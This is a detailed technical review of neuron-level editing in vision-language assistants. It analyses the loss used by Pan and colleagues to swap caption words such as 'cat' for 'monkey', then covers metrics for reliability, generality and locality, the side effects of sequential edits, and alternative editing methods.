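Pan and colleagues don't discuss which change minimises their loss. The analysis below follows from their printed formula, assuming their code matches it.

Let $d = u_{\text{monkey}} - u_{\text{cat}}$. Substituting $w' = w + \Delta w$ into the loss gives

$$\text{loss} = -\,o\,(w \cdot d) - o\,(\Delta w \cdot d) + \beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert$$

The term with $w$ is a constant, because the original write vector doesn't change during the descent. For a change of a given length $r$, the loss is lowest when $\Delta w$ points along $d$, or in the opposite direction if the activation is negative. The loss is then

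$$\text{constant} + (\beta - A)\,r, \qquad A = |o|\,\lVert d \rVert$$

where $A$ is the size of the activation times the distance between the two unembedding vectors.

If $A$ is below the penalty weight, any change increases the loss, so the best edit is no change. If $A$ is above it, a longer change always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the descent would keep lengthening the write vector for as long as it ran. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine the size of the edit.

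If a neuron has an activation of 3 and the two words' unembedding vectors are 2 apart, $A$ is 6, and the loss falls by 2 for every unit of length of $\Delta w$. Software usually treats the penalty's gradient as zero when $\Delta w$ is exactly zero, so the first step has a length of 0.001 × 6 = 0.006. Each later step adds 0.001 × (6 − 4) = 0.002. After 1,000 steps, $\Delta w$ has a length of about 2, and the neuron adds about 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 points to the lead of "monkey" over "cat". After 2,000 steps, it would add about 24.

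If the activation is halved to 1.5, $A$ is 3 and the loss rises by 1 for every unit of the change's length. The first step moves the change 0.003 away from zero, and the penalty then pulls it back by 0.001 per step. The change stays near zero for the rest of the run, and its length never exceeds about 0.007, so the neuron is practically unedited.

A penalty on the squared length, $\beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$, would avoid both problems. The loss would then always have a single minimum, at

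$$\Delta w = \frac{o\,(u_{\text{monkey}} - u_{\text{cat}})}{2\beta}$$

A one-line calculation would replace the 1,000 steps. The table compares the two penalties for the same two neurons. The "points" measure how much the edited neuron adds to the lead of "monkey" over "cat" before the final layer normalisation.

| | Activation 3, distance 2 | Activation 1.5, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 6 | 3 |
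| Printed loss: length of the change | about 2 | under 0.01 |
| Printed loss: points added | about 12 | under 0.03 |
| Squared penalty: length of the change | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Squared penalty: points added | 4.5 | 1.1 |

With the squared penalty, doubling the activation multiplies the effect by four. With the printed loss, it turns an edit with no effect into one with an effect of 12 points. The highest contribution score that Pan and colleagues list for any noun in LLaVA is 3.7. Above the threshold, the effect is roughly $A(A - 4)$ points, so it grows quickly, from 5 points at an $A$ of 5 to 32 points at an $A$ of 8. A neuron's activation varies between photographs, so the same neuron could get a large change from one picture of a cat and none from another. This could be why the standard settings worked for most images but not all of them.

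The code may square the penalty even though the paper omits the square. The published settings would suit a squared penalty well, since 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 would bring the change to within 0.03% of its minimum. However, the preprint by Pan and colleagues gives the same unsquared length. The instructions they released with their code don't show whether the code squares the penalty, because they describe scripts for finding neurons but none for editing them.

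The published swaps are weak evidence too. They changed the captions, which under the printed loss means that at least one edited neuron had an $A$ above 4, unless the two words had almost equal scores beforehand. Pan and colleagues report neither the activations nor the distances, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

The size of the change also depends on the kind of gradient descent. The numbers above assume plain gradient descent, which the paper's description suggests. Adam, the optimiser most people use to train neural networks, moves each entry by about the learning rate at each step, however steep the loss is. Over 1,000 steps, it could produce a change of length about 70 for any neuron above the threshold, twice the length of the random noise that broke several captions.

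### Five neurons as a switch

The change $\Delta w$ depends only on the neuron's activation and the two unembedding vectors. The original write vector doesn't affect it, so it doesn't matter whether the neuron used to promote "cat", "tax" or nothing recognisable. The changes to all five neurons lie along the same line and differ only in size and sign.

Whenever an edited neuron is active, it writes what it wrote before plus a multiple of "monkey minus cat". This addition outweighs the neuron's original push towards "cat". In the white cat photograph, all five additions happen at the token "white" and sum to one vector along "monkey minus cat". Adding that vector to the running state at that token, without editing the neurons, would have the same direct effect. Editing the neurons makes the addition happen only in contexts where they are active.

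This is why five equally active neurons that never promoted "cat" might work about as well, as the previous section suggested. They would get the same changes and add the same vector. The neurons should only need to be active before "cat" and inactive the rest of the time. Contribution scores only partly select for this, because they come from a single photograph.

The toy model from the first section illustrates the procedure. Its unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for "monkey", so the distance between them is about 1.41. Neuron A has an activation of 3 and an $A$ of 4.24, just above the threshold. Neuron B has an activation of 2 and an $A$ of 2.83, which is below the threshold, so it stays the same. After 1,000 steps, neuron A's write vector changes from (0.5, 0) to about (0.33, 0.17).

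| | "cat" | "monkey" | "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| After the edit | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

"Monkey" now has the highest score, although neuron A still adds more to the score for "cat" (2.5) than to the score for "monkey" (2.0). The swap works because "cat" had only a small lead. The edit also raises the score for "tree" by 1, twice as much as the score for "monkey", because the unembedding vector for "tree" in the toy model is (−1, 1), which equals the vector for "monkey" minus the vector for "cat". In a real vocabulary, the edit will raise the score of every token whose vector resembles that difference, whether or not the token has anything to do with monkeys.

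### Where the change should spread

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of edit to stop text-only models from reciting passages from their training data. The paper edits write vectors because silencing a neuron removes its whole contribution, while a new write vector can change one part and keep the rest. The edit also leaves the neuron's activation unchanged for the same input to the layer. But the new weights apply wherever the model uses the neuron, and the edit can change the scores of other words and the activations of later neurons. The paper therefore measures side effects.

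For the swap from "cat" to "monkey", the formula allows some definite predictions. Pan and colleagues tested few of them.

If one of the five neurons is also active before "dog", the edit will raise "monkey" in photographs of dogs too. The size of the increase depends on the distances between the word vectors. If the vectors for "cat", "monkey" and "dog" are all 2 apart, the edit raises "monkey" relative to "dog" by half as much as relative to "cat", which is 2 points per unit of activation with the change from the worked example. A neuron with an activation of 1 in the dog photograph would then change "dog" to "monkey" if "dog" had led by less than 2 points. Pan and colleagues tried an edited model on a photograph without the object being replaced, and the caption stayed the same. But the photograph showed a river and a waterfall, and the caption mentioned no animal, so a neuron for animals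 in general would probably have been inactive. Some of the neurons they found promote "animal" or rank high for more than one object, so a test on dogs and horses would have been more demanding.

If a neuron is active whenever "cat" comes next, with or without a picture, editing it to replace "cat" with "monkey" also affects conversations with no image. A user who types "The animal that purrs is a" may then get "monkey". Pan and colleagues tested only captions, so their results don't show whether this happens.

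An edit that replaces "cat" with "monkey" may not work for plurals, because "cats" is usually a separate token with its own unembedding vector. The edit lowers "cats" to the extent that its vector resembles the one for "cat", and raises "monkey" more directly than "monkeys". For a photograph of two cats, the edited model could still write "two cats", which would be a failure of generality, or it could write "two monkey". It might also write "two monkeys", because it favours a plural after "two" and the edit only has to make the right animal more likely. The algorithm does not ensure the correct plural, and the paper does not test whether a swap changes both a singular and its plural.

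If the tokenizer splits the target word into pieces, such as "mon" and "key", the algorithm can promote only one of them. After "mon", the model has to produce "key" without help from the edit, although its image tokens still represent a cat, and "monster" or "monitor" might be just as likely. If the source word is split, the edit suppresses its first piece and, with it, other words that start the same way.

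A neuron that is active just before "cat" may still be active just after it. If so, once it has been edited to replace "cat" with "monkey", it will push towards "monkey" again after the caption already says "monkey". Some of the published captions do repeat the new word. Edits much stronger than necessary make this more likely, and the loss as printed does nothing to prevent them.

**Neurons with negative activations.** In LLaMA models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the running state, one of which first goes through the non-linear function, so it can be negative. A neuron can then have a high score for "cat" because its write vector points away from "cat" and its activation is −3. The algorithm shifts such a neuron's write vector towards "cat minus monkey", and the negative activation turns this into a push towards "monkey". In any context where the same neuron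 has a positive activation, the edit will promote "cat" instead. How often this happens is unclear, since the published lists give scores and not activations.

### Stated limits and a later loss

Pan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. They studied only neurons in feed-forward layers, although attention may also help identify what is in the image and produce the output. They considered one neuron at a time and left the joint effect of several neurons for later work. They also note that the edit replaces one token with another, which they call insufficient because many words consist of several tokens.

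Yang, Pan and colleagues, in *FiNE*, a later paper from the same group, changed the loss. The edit itself is the same, a vector added to the write vector of each chosen neuron. But the new loss measures what the edited model does, and it has three parts:

- The main part is the negative logarithm of the probability that the edited model gives to the whole target, which may be several tokens long.
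- A second part compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's at the earlier positions of the prompt, and grows as they diverge.
- The last part penalises the edited model for producing the target again right after it has just produced it.

This fixes the problem with the printed loss. The negative logarithm of a probability can't go below zero, and its slope flattens as the probability approaches 1, so the loss does less to enlarge the edit once the target is very likely. The repetition penalty addresses the fault predicted above. However, every step now requires running the edited model and backpropagating through it, which the original algorithm avoided.

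*FiNE* tests its edits on text, for example by changing the model's answer about which city hosts the next Olympic Games or making its replies safer, so it doesn't show that the new loss works for image descriptions. According to its introduction, the extension to assistants such as Qwen3-VL covers locating neurons. The part of the loss that compares predictions covers only the prompt used for the edit, so it would do little for dogs, or for text about cats in other sentences.

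### Rewriting what a neuron reads

A swap changes what a neuron writes but not its activation, so the editor has to find neurons that are active at the right moment. Rewriting the input weights too lets the editor control when the neuron is active. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Read-out* to correct an assistant's answers, rather than to replace a true word with a false one.

They asked assistants about the technical quality of photographs and compared the logits of "good" and "poor" for the next word. Across five assistants and four collections of rated images, the rank correlation between this score and human ratings was between 0.50 and 0.81, where 1 means the same ordering. The models held more information about quality than their answers showed. On KonIQ, a collection of ordinary photographs, a linear formula fitted to the running state after the last layer reached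 0.84 to 0.91, while the models' own answers reached 0.54 to 0.80. Most of the loss came at the final step, where the model turns the state into a word. The answers gave more credit to colourful pictures than people did, and less to sharp ones.

Li and colleagues repaired this step by replacing a single neuron in the last feed-forward layer. They chose one with small weights, which can be overwritten with little loss, and a nearly constant gate (the factor of the activation that passes through the non-linear function). They didn't choose it for its connection with "good" or "poor". Because the gate barely changes, the activation depends almost linearly on the other weighted sum, which they rewrote.

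They then computed new input weights and a new write vector for the neuron. The input weights come from a regression that makes the neuron's activation track human ratings. It used 2,000 rated photographs, each paired with 12 wordings of the question. The write vector points along "good minus poor", corrected for the final layer normalisation, which the swap algorithm ignores. Because the regression has a squared penalty, it can be solved with a formula, which takes about two seconds once the model has processed all 24,000 combinations of photograph and question. Gradient descent on the same weights gave similar results.

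Among 40 random neurons rewritten in the same way, the five whose gates varied by at most 10% came within 0.01 of the main result on KonIQ. All 17 whose gates varied by more than 50% did worse, by 0.03 to 0.23. This agrees with the point about the swap, that an edited neuron's usefulness depends on when it is active and not on what it used to write.

The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings before and after the edit, for 12 wordings that Li and colleagues had not used in the regression. KADID consists of photographs with artificial damage such as added noise. The last two columns show a side effect on text. They give how much more the model favours "good" over "poor" after positive sentences from film reviews than after negative ones, which should be well above zero.

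| Assistant | KonIQ before | KonIQ after | KADID before | KADID after | Text contrast before | Text contrast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.642 | 0.800 | 0.546 | 0.593 | 1.75 | −0.77 to −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.742 | 0.842 | 0.698 | 0.640 | 2.25 | −2.11 to −1.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.709 | 0.834 | 0.686 | 0.632 | 1.58 | −0.68 to −0.48 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.570 | 0.791 | 0.496 | 0.572 | not measured | not measured |

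The edit produced a large improvement on ordinary photographs, including ones not used in the regression, but it made the two larger Qwen models worse on artificially damaged images. An edit fitted to KonIQ gave no gain on AI-generated images until Li and colleagues refitted it on such images.

The text columns come closest to testing the prediction about conversations without images. The rewritten neuron is active at every token, with or without an image. After the edit, all three Qwen models favoured "good" more following a negative review than following a positive one. The edit also raised the smallest model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) by 1.5 to 3.8%.

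Tests that involved images would have missed this. Accuracy on questions about what a picture looks like changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the models answered all 40 simple factual questions as before. The swap's effect would differ in size, because Li and colleagues chose a neuron that is always active, while Pan and colleagues chose neurons that are active before one noun. A swap should do less damage to text in general, but more to text about cats.

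Li and colleagues tried to protect text by requiring the new input weights to give exactly zero for 130 sentences without images. On ten short reviews in the same format as those sentences, this restored the contrast between "good" and "poor" in the Qwen models. On the sentences from film reviews, the smallest model kept 87% of its original contrast, but the two larger ones kept only 21 to 24%. Using general text for the constraint instead of the 130 sentences did no better. Editing a neuron in the image encoder would avoid the problem, since text never passes through it. One such edit to the smallest model preserved the contrast but gave a lower score on KonIQ (0.759 against 0.801).

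The wording of the question mattered as much as the choice of neuron. An edit fitted to one wording reached 0.83 for that wording and averaged 0.72 for 12 new ones, while an edit fitted to 12 wordings reached 0.80 for both those wordings and the new ones. But the second edit barely changed the answers to a different kind of question ("Is this a high-quality image?"). Pan and colleagues computed each swap from one photograph and one request, so their edits may well be similarly tied to that request.

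Retraining the whole model, the usual alternative, scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher than the edit on KonIQ when Li and colleagues asked the question in the wording used for training. Without a constraint, the retrained models lost 4 to 44 points of accuracy on questions about what pictures look like, and the fully retrained ones answered factual questions with remarks about image quality. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers prevented this in a 4-billion-parameter model, with 16 to 21 minutes of training.

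The edit also damaged free text, where between 5.5 and 13% of the edited Gemma model's descriptions broke down into repetitions of "poor". A neuron that promotes "poor" at every token keeps doing so after the model has written the word. An edited "cat" neuron would likewise keep promoting "monkey" if it stayed active after the noun.

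## Testing an edit for success, generality and unwanted changes

The swap algorithm doesn't use the finished caption, so its loss can't show whether the assistant now writes "monkey". Running the edited model on a photograph shows this, but one run tests very little of what the edit may have changed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for scoring edits to an assistant's answers about images, and with small changes they also work for captions.

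### Scores for a swap

Suppose someone attempts $N$ swaps. Swap $j$ replaces source word $s_j$ with target word $t_j$, and its algorithm uses photograph $x_j$ and request $q_j$. Let $H_j(x,q)$ be 1 if the edited model's answer to photograph $x$ and request $q$ contains $t_j$ and not $s_j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H_j(x_j, q_j)$$

$$\text{generality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{(x,q)\in G_j} H_j(x,q)$$

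The set $G_j$ holds other photographs of the same object and other wordings of the request. It should include only cases where the unedited model's description contains the source word, since otherwise there is nothing to swap.

Locality needs four scores, because an edit can do well on one and badly on another. For the rest of the same caption, the strict score is the share of swaps in which the new caption equals the old one with $s_j$ replaced by $t_j$. A softer score compares the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) of the old caption, $A$, with those of the new one, $B$. It leaves out the source word and the first use of the target word, so a repeated target counts as an added word. The score is

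$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For photographs without the object and for questions without any image, one formula serves with two different test sets $D$. Here $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the edited one:

$$\text{locality}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[f'(d) = f(d)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. The score for general ability is the drop in accuracy on a standard test, $\text{acc}(f) - \text{acc}(f')$.

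Each of these scores is easy to maximise alone. A model that answers "monkey" to everything has perfect reliability and generality, and an unedited model has perfect locality. A single locality score can also miss large unwanted changes. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder, all text-only answers stayed the same, because text never passes through the encoder, but only 5 to 24% of answers to unrelated questions about the same image did.

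Exact matching also misses changes in probability that don't alter the output. Say the original model gives "dog" a probability of 80%, "monkey" 10% and some third word 10%, and the edited model gives them 55%, 40% and 5%. Both models write "dog", so the caption counts as unchanged even though "monkey" has become four times as likely. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* therefore compares the full next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.23 in this example. It also tests other contexts that legitimately need the same words as the edited one, which for the cat swap would be texts where "cat" is the right answer.

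### Twelve captions of one cat

In the main published test of swaps, Pan and colleagues used the photograph of the white cat and replaced "cat" with four targets in each of three assistants. Before the edits, LLaVA and InstructBLIP wrote "a white cat sleeping in a tree", and mPLUG-Owl2 wrote "a white cat sleeping on a tree branch".

| Assistant | Target | Caption after the swap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
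| LLaVA | monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | 1.00 |
| LLaVA | clock | a white clock sitting on a tree stump | 0.40 |
| LLaVA | iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | 0.40 |
| LLaVA | food | a white food in a tree | 0.67 |
| InstructBLIP | monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | 1.00 |
| InstructBLIP | clock | a white clock sleeping in a tree | 1.00 |
| InstructBLIP | iPhone | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump | 0.33 |
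| InstructBLIP | food | a white food sleeping in a tree | 1.00 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | monkey | a white monkey sleeping on a tree branch | 1.00 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | clock | a clock clocking in a tree trunk | 0.17 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | iPhone | a white iPhone sitting on a tree branch | 0.60 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | food | a white food food sleeping on a tree branch | 0.80 |

All 12 captions contain the target and none contains "cat". The rest of the caption is unchanged in only 5. LLaVA's clock caption keeps "white" and "tree", loses "sleeping" and gains "sitting" and "stump", so 2 of 5 words match. In mPLUG-Owl2's clock caption, only "tree" remains. The mean overlap is 0.70.

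All three swaps to "monkey" left the rest of the description unchanged, but only two of the nine swaps to other targets did. Monkeys are sometimes white and sleep in trees, so those details can still fit after the swap. A test that only swaps animals for similar ones would therefore show better locality than one that turns animals into telephones.

Perfect locality may not be desirable. It gives "a white clock sleeping in a tree", which changes only one word, as intended, but makes no sense. LLaVA's clock on a tree stump makes more sense but scores 0.40. The sleeping clock is better if the goal is to find and replace a word, and the clock on the stump is better if the goal is the description that a real clock would get. For the second goal, a better reference caption is the unedited model's description of the same photograph with a clock edited into it. Sato and Takagi used this kind of reference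 for removals.

### Telling a consequence from damage

An assistant chooses each word based on the words before it, so the original model might also have followed "clock" with "sitting on a tree stump". One quick test, which Pan and colleagues don't report, is to give the unedited assistant the photograph and the opening "An image of a white clock", and let it finish the sentence. If it also puts the clock on a stump, the stump follows from the word "clock". If it writes something else, the edited weights are probably responsible for the stump.

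This control can't explain changes before the target word, because the word cannot have caused them. In mPLUG-Owl2's "a clock clocking", "white" is already missing when "clock" appears. The edited neurons were presumably active at "a", one token too early, and promoted "clock" strongly enough that the model skipped the adjective. The same happened in LLaVA, where a swap to "mouse" changed "a small white dog standing on a tiled floor" to a caption that began "a mouse in a pink dress".

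Six of the ten edited captions for that photograph mention a dress, although the original caption doesn't. Several of those six keep the dog and replace the floor, and the dog is probably wearing the dress. Overlap counts both true and invented new details as changes, so someone has to check new words against the photograph.

### Sixty more swaps and no success rate

The dog example comes from an appendix where Pan and colleagues list 60 more swaps in LLaVA, on four photographs. The results look less tidy than the cat captions.

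- **Target word:** In 52 of the 60 captions, the target appears as a word of its own. In the other eight it appears only inside a longer word: "waterlogged", "hallway", "cloudy", "roadside", "snowy", "sunny", "human-like" and "horse-drawn".
- **Source word:** "Trees" survived both the swap to "wild" and the swap to "cloud". Counting the captions that have the target as a separate word and lack the source leaves 51, or 85%.
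- **Rest of the caption:** Only two captions are otherwise unchanged. Both replace the rock in "surrounded by trees and a large rock", one with a house and the other with a building. A few others come close, such as a swap from "man" to "woman" that also turned "a large rock" into "rocks".
- **Repetition:** Five captions double the new word outright, as in "a large bear bear nearby". This fits the prediction that an edited neuron may stay active after the noun.

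Even the 85% figure overstates the edits' success. When the target for "butterfly" was "light", LLaVA wrote "a light red flower with white petals", using the word as an adjective for a pale colour. The algorithm raises the score of a token, and the model can then use that token in a different sense or as part of a longer word, as when "hall" became "hallway".

Pan and colleagues don't report a success rate for their swaps, or a score for generality or locality, in either the paper or its appendix. They present the swaps as examples and don't explain how they chose them, so the number of failures they left out is unknown. Their four quantitative measures all describe the neurons before any edit.

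Measuring reliability would take few captions. If a method succeeds on all of 29 randomly chosen swaps, its true success rate is above 90% with 95% confidence, because a method with a rate of exactly 90% would succeed 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). The 12 cat captions would support a rate above 78% if they were a random sample, but they all come from one photograph and one source word.

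### One more bird

There is less evidence on generality. Pan and colleagues edited LLaVA on a photograph of a bird on a beach, once to replace "bird" with "cat" and once to replace it with "horse". They then showed each edited model two other photographs.

One of them showed a bird that the original model had described as "possibly a pigeon", standing in a puddle on a city street. The edited models wrote "a cat sitting in a puddle of water" and "a horse in a pond, surrounded by leaves and water". Both swaps carried over to this photograph, but both captions left out the city street. Excluding the pigeon, which should disappear, the overlap is 0.33 for the cat and 0.13 for the horse. The swap to "cat" had left the rest of the beach caption unchanged, so a swap can leave other details alone on the photograph used to make it and still change them on another.

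The other photograph was the river landscape from the previous section, and its caption stayed the same word for word under both edits. This is a mild test, and the only published one that applies a swap to an image without the object.

Both photographs came with the usual request to describe the image in few words. No published test of a swap uses another wording, a question without an image or a standard benchmark, so there is no data for the scores above on generality across wordings, text-only locality or general ability.

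### A different word or a different animal

After an edit changes "cat" to "monkey" in a description, the assistant might treat the picture as showing a monkey, or it might still treat it as showing a cat and only replace the word. Questions whose answer is neither word can distinguish these two cases.

| Question about the cat photograph | If only the word changed | If the animal changed |
|---|---|---|
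| Is there a cat in this picture? | Yes | No |
| Is the animal a feline? | Yes | No |
| Describe the picture in German. | "Katze" | "Affe" |
| What sound does this animal make? | It meows | It screeches or chatters |
| What does it hunt? | Mice and birds | Mostly nothing, it eats fruit |
| Which is it, (A) a cat or (B) a monkey? Answer with a letter. | A | B |

Each question needs a fresh conversation, because an assistant that has already written "monkey" may stay consistent with its own text. Each yes-or-no question also needs a counterpart with the opposite expected answer, such as "Is there a monkey in this picture?", to catch an assistant that says yes to everything.

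The way the edit works makes the answers in the middle column more likely. The algorithm pushes along the difference between two unembedding vectors, so the scores for "feline" and "Katze" fall only as much as their vectors resemble the one for "cat". And if the edited neurons act mainly at the last token, the image tokens still represent a cat. This isn't certain, because a neuron that is also active at the image tokens would add its new vector there too, and later layers could use it.

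Pan and colleagues didn't ask any of these questions, but some of their captions offer hints. After edits that changed a sleeping cat to a clock or to food, InstructBLIP still described the new object as sleeping. When an edit changed a rock in a forest to a ball, LLaVA wrote "a large ball of moss", and when the target was "human", it wrote of a "human-like figure made of leaves". These captions seem to fit a forced word to a scene that hasn't changed. They are only hints, because a picture full of trees would suggest moss and leaves even if the rock itself had gone.

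How much an edit must change depends on its purpose. Pan and colleagues suggest using their edits to suppress sensitive words and to reduce hallucination, in which an assistant describes objects that aren't in the picture. Changing the assistant's wording is enough to suppress a sensitive word, but an assistant that no longer writes "dog" and still answers "yes" when asked whether the picture contains a dog is still hallucinating.

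### Word patterns or knowledge

Researchers have also had this argument about text-only models, usually with examples such as the capital of Canada. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the claim that feed-forward layers store facts like entries in a memory, so that changing a few neurons changes a fact. They concluded that this is at best an oversimplification, and that the layers hold "token expression patterns".

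As part of their case, Niu and colleagues show that the same method finds neurons for grammar. They looked in BERT, an older language model, for the neurons behind "this", "that", "these" and "those". One neuron turned up in 100% of the noun pairs with "these" or "those". Setting its activation to zero made plural words such as "several" and "various" less likely. The same edit also suppressed "scattered", which is not a plural word but usually comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Silencing the neuron changed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for this kind of neuron edit.

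Those rates apply to edits that scale activations. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, did far better on the edited sentence itself, scoring 96 to 100% in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. So Niu and colleagues added two harder tests of whether an edit carries over to synonyms and whether it holds in reverse. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL send people with a toothache to a lawyer, the model still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still wrote that Ottawa was the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". Scores on both tests were much lower than on the edited sentence.

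The synonym test can be applied directly to captions, with "kitten" in place of "tooth pain". The reverse test is weaker evidence, because a model could store a fact twice, once for each direction, and an edit to one copy would fail the test even though it changed real knowledge. One of the printed examples is not a failure, since Rome can remain the capital of Italy after it becomes the capital of Canada.

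Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that locating a fact by causal tracing doesn't tell an editor where to edit it. But they reject the further suggestion that understanding the mechanism better may not help, and instead blame the narrow focus on feed-forward weights. The unlearning experiments by Guo and colleagues support Niu and colleagues on the value of understanding. But the edits that best withstood a change in the form of the question were to feed-forward layers, which is hard to explain if those layers hold only patterns of wording.

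### Side effects of later neuron edits

The best measurements of neuron edits in vision-language assistants come from *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They edited facts about pictured people and things rather than object words, but they chose neurons with Pan and colleagues' contribution score and changed the same write vectors.

Each fact had three kinds of question: one with an image and the name, one with an image and a phrase like "the person in the image", and one with the name alone. In InstructBLIP, the 50 top-scoring neurons for the two kinds of image question had an overlap of about 0.93. The overlap between image questions and text-only questions was 0.018 in InstructBLIP and around 0.3 in Qwen-VL.

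This separation is a drawback for a fact edit, because the correction may not reach text-only questions, but it would help a caption swap, which is meant to leave text-only conversations alone. However, FiNE, the later method from the group of Pan and colleagues, computed its edits from questions with images, and its success rate on text-only questions about the same facts was still 68 to 93%. An edit made with an image therefore often does affect text-only conversations, at least if the loss covers the whole answer, as FiNE's does.

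The table also includes DECODE, a method by Fu and colleagues that edits the neurons for image questions and the neurons for text questions in separate steps. All figures are out of 100, and success means an exact match with the new answer.

| Assistant | Method | Success, with image | Success, text only | Locality, with image | Locality, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 86 | 68 | 49 | 40 |
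| | DECODE | 92 | 96 | 45 | 46 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | FiNE | 97 | 93 | 34 | 28 |
| | DECODE | 91 | 94 | 56 | 54 |
| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 92 | 80 | 18 | 19 |
| | DECODE | 98 | 93 | 94 | 69 |

Locality here is the cosine similarity between the outputs before and after the edit, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that 40% of answers stayed the same. Still, changing only a few neurons doesn't guarantee a small effect. FiNE's locality is below 50 in every column, even though its loss penalizes drift from the original model.

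The number of neurons edited also matters. When Fu and colleagues edited the neurons for both kinds of question together, average performance rose but locality fell. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) tested FiNE on text models with 1 to 20 neurons per token and similarly found that using more neurons helped an edit carry over to related questions but slightly lowered locality. It also found that the model's fluency dropped significantly unless some layers were excluded from the edit.

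### Many edits in one model

Pan and colleagues start every swap from a fresh model, but someone using swaps in practice would apply them one after another to the same copy. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that tests of single edits miss how small unwanted changes add up and how later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

Fu and colleagues leave sequences of edits to future work, so the evidence comes from edits to whole layers or to text models. It is mostly bad:

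- Gu and colleagues edited whole layers of vision-language assistants, and their own method fell to near zero on reliability and generality after 10 edits in a row. They blame the small network that computes the weight changes, which they had trained on the original model's weights and which loses its grip as those weights move. LiveEdit, which adds a new module for each edit and switches it on only for matching questions, held steady through 100.
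- *ReasonEdit* (2026) edited assistants thousands of times and checked a random batch of earlier edits after every 200. Methods that update weights declined in reliability and generality, while methods that store edits outside the weights held up better.
- In text models, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied up to 1,000 edits in sequence. Under realistic testing, the average reliability was 9.3% for all methods except one form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. Average locality was 21.3%.
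- *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that two leading weight-editing methods failed after 2,000 sequential edits to an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, losing general ability along with the edits. Applying 10,000 edits together in one batch still worked.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for why models can collapse after many successive edits. A weight matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, and a model's general abilities depend closely on those it amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Protecting them kept models usable through as many as 20,000 edits.

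It's unclear how quickly neuron swaps would run into this. Each swap changes only about five write vectors, but the printed loss doesn't limit the length of the change. Interference could also start with the second swap if two source words share a neuron. L27.U2461, for example, appears as LLaVA's top neuron for both a cat and a dog. Suppose someone swaps "dog" for "mouse" and then "cat" for "monkey". Assume that the four words' unembedding vectors are at right angles to each other and 2 apart, and that each swap gives this neuron a change of length 2, as in the earlier example. At an activation of 3, the neuron now adds 6 points to "mouse" and 6 to "monkey", whichever animal is in the photograph. The choice between the two words then depends on the neurons that the swaps don't share and on the rest of the model. The second swap doesn't correct this, because its calculation ignores what the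 write vector already contains.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* describes a protocol that would catch such interference. It applies the same 100 edits to one model in three random orders, never restoring the original weights. After 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits, it retests all earlier edits and repeats the general ability checks. For swaps, the retests would need photographs of both animals.

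## Editing image representations and attention instead of neurons

After a neuron swap, the image tokens probably still represent a cat, and the edited neurons make the model more likely to say "monkey". An editor could instead change the image tokens, so that every later step uses the altered representation, or change which part of the image the attention heads attend to. All the methods in this section edit activations, so they stop working once the editor switches them off.

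### Replacing a concept in the image tokens

The most direct alternative to a neuron swap comes from research on how assistants read printed words. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random English words on photographs and asked assistants to transcribe them. They scored each attention head by applying the logit lens to its output at the last token and averaging the probability of the printed word over 1,024 images. They then selected the top 10% of heads, which is 115 of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with their average outputs, the assistant could no longer transcribe the words. Doing the same to random heads in the late layers reduced performance less.

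These heads also work on parts of a picture that contain no text. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers".

Besides choosing which positions to read, a head converts the running state it finds there into something it adds at its own position. The conversion uses two fixed matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Feucht and colleagues multiplied these for each head and summed the products over the selected set $\mathcal{O}$:

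$$L = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{O}} W_O^{(l,h)}\, W_V^{(l,h)}$$

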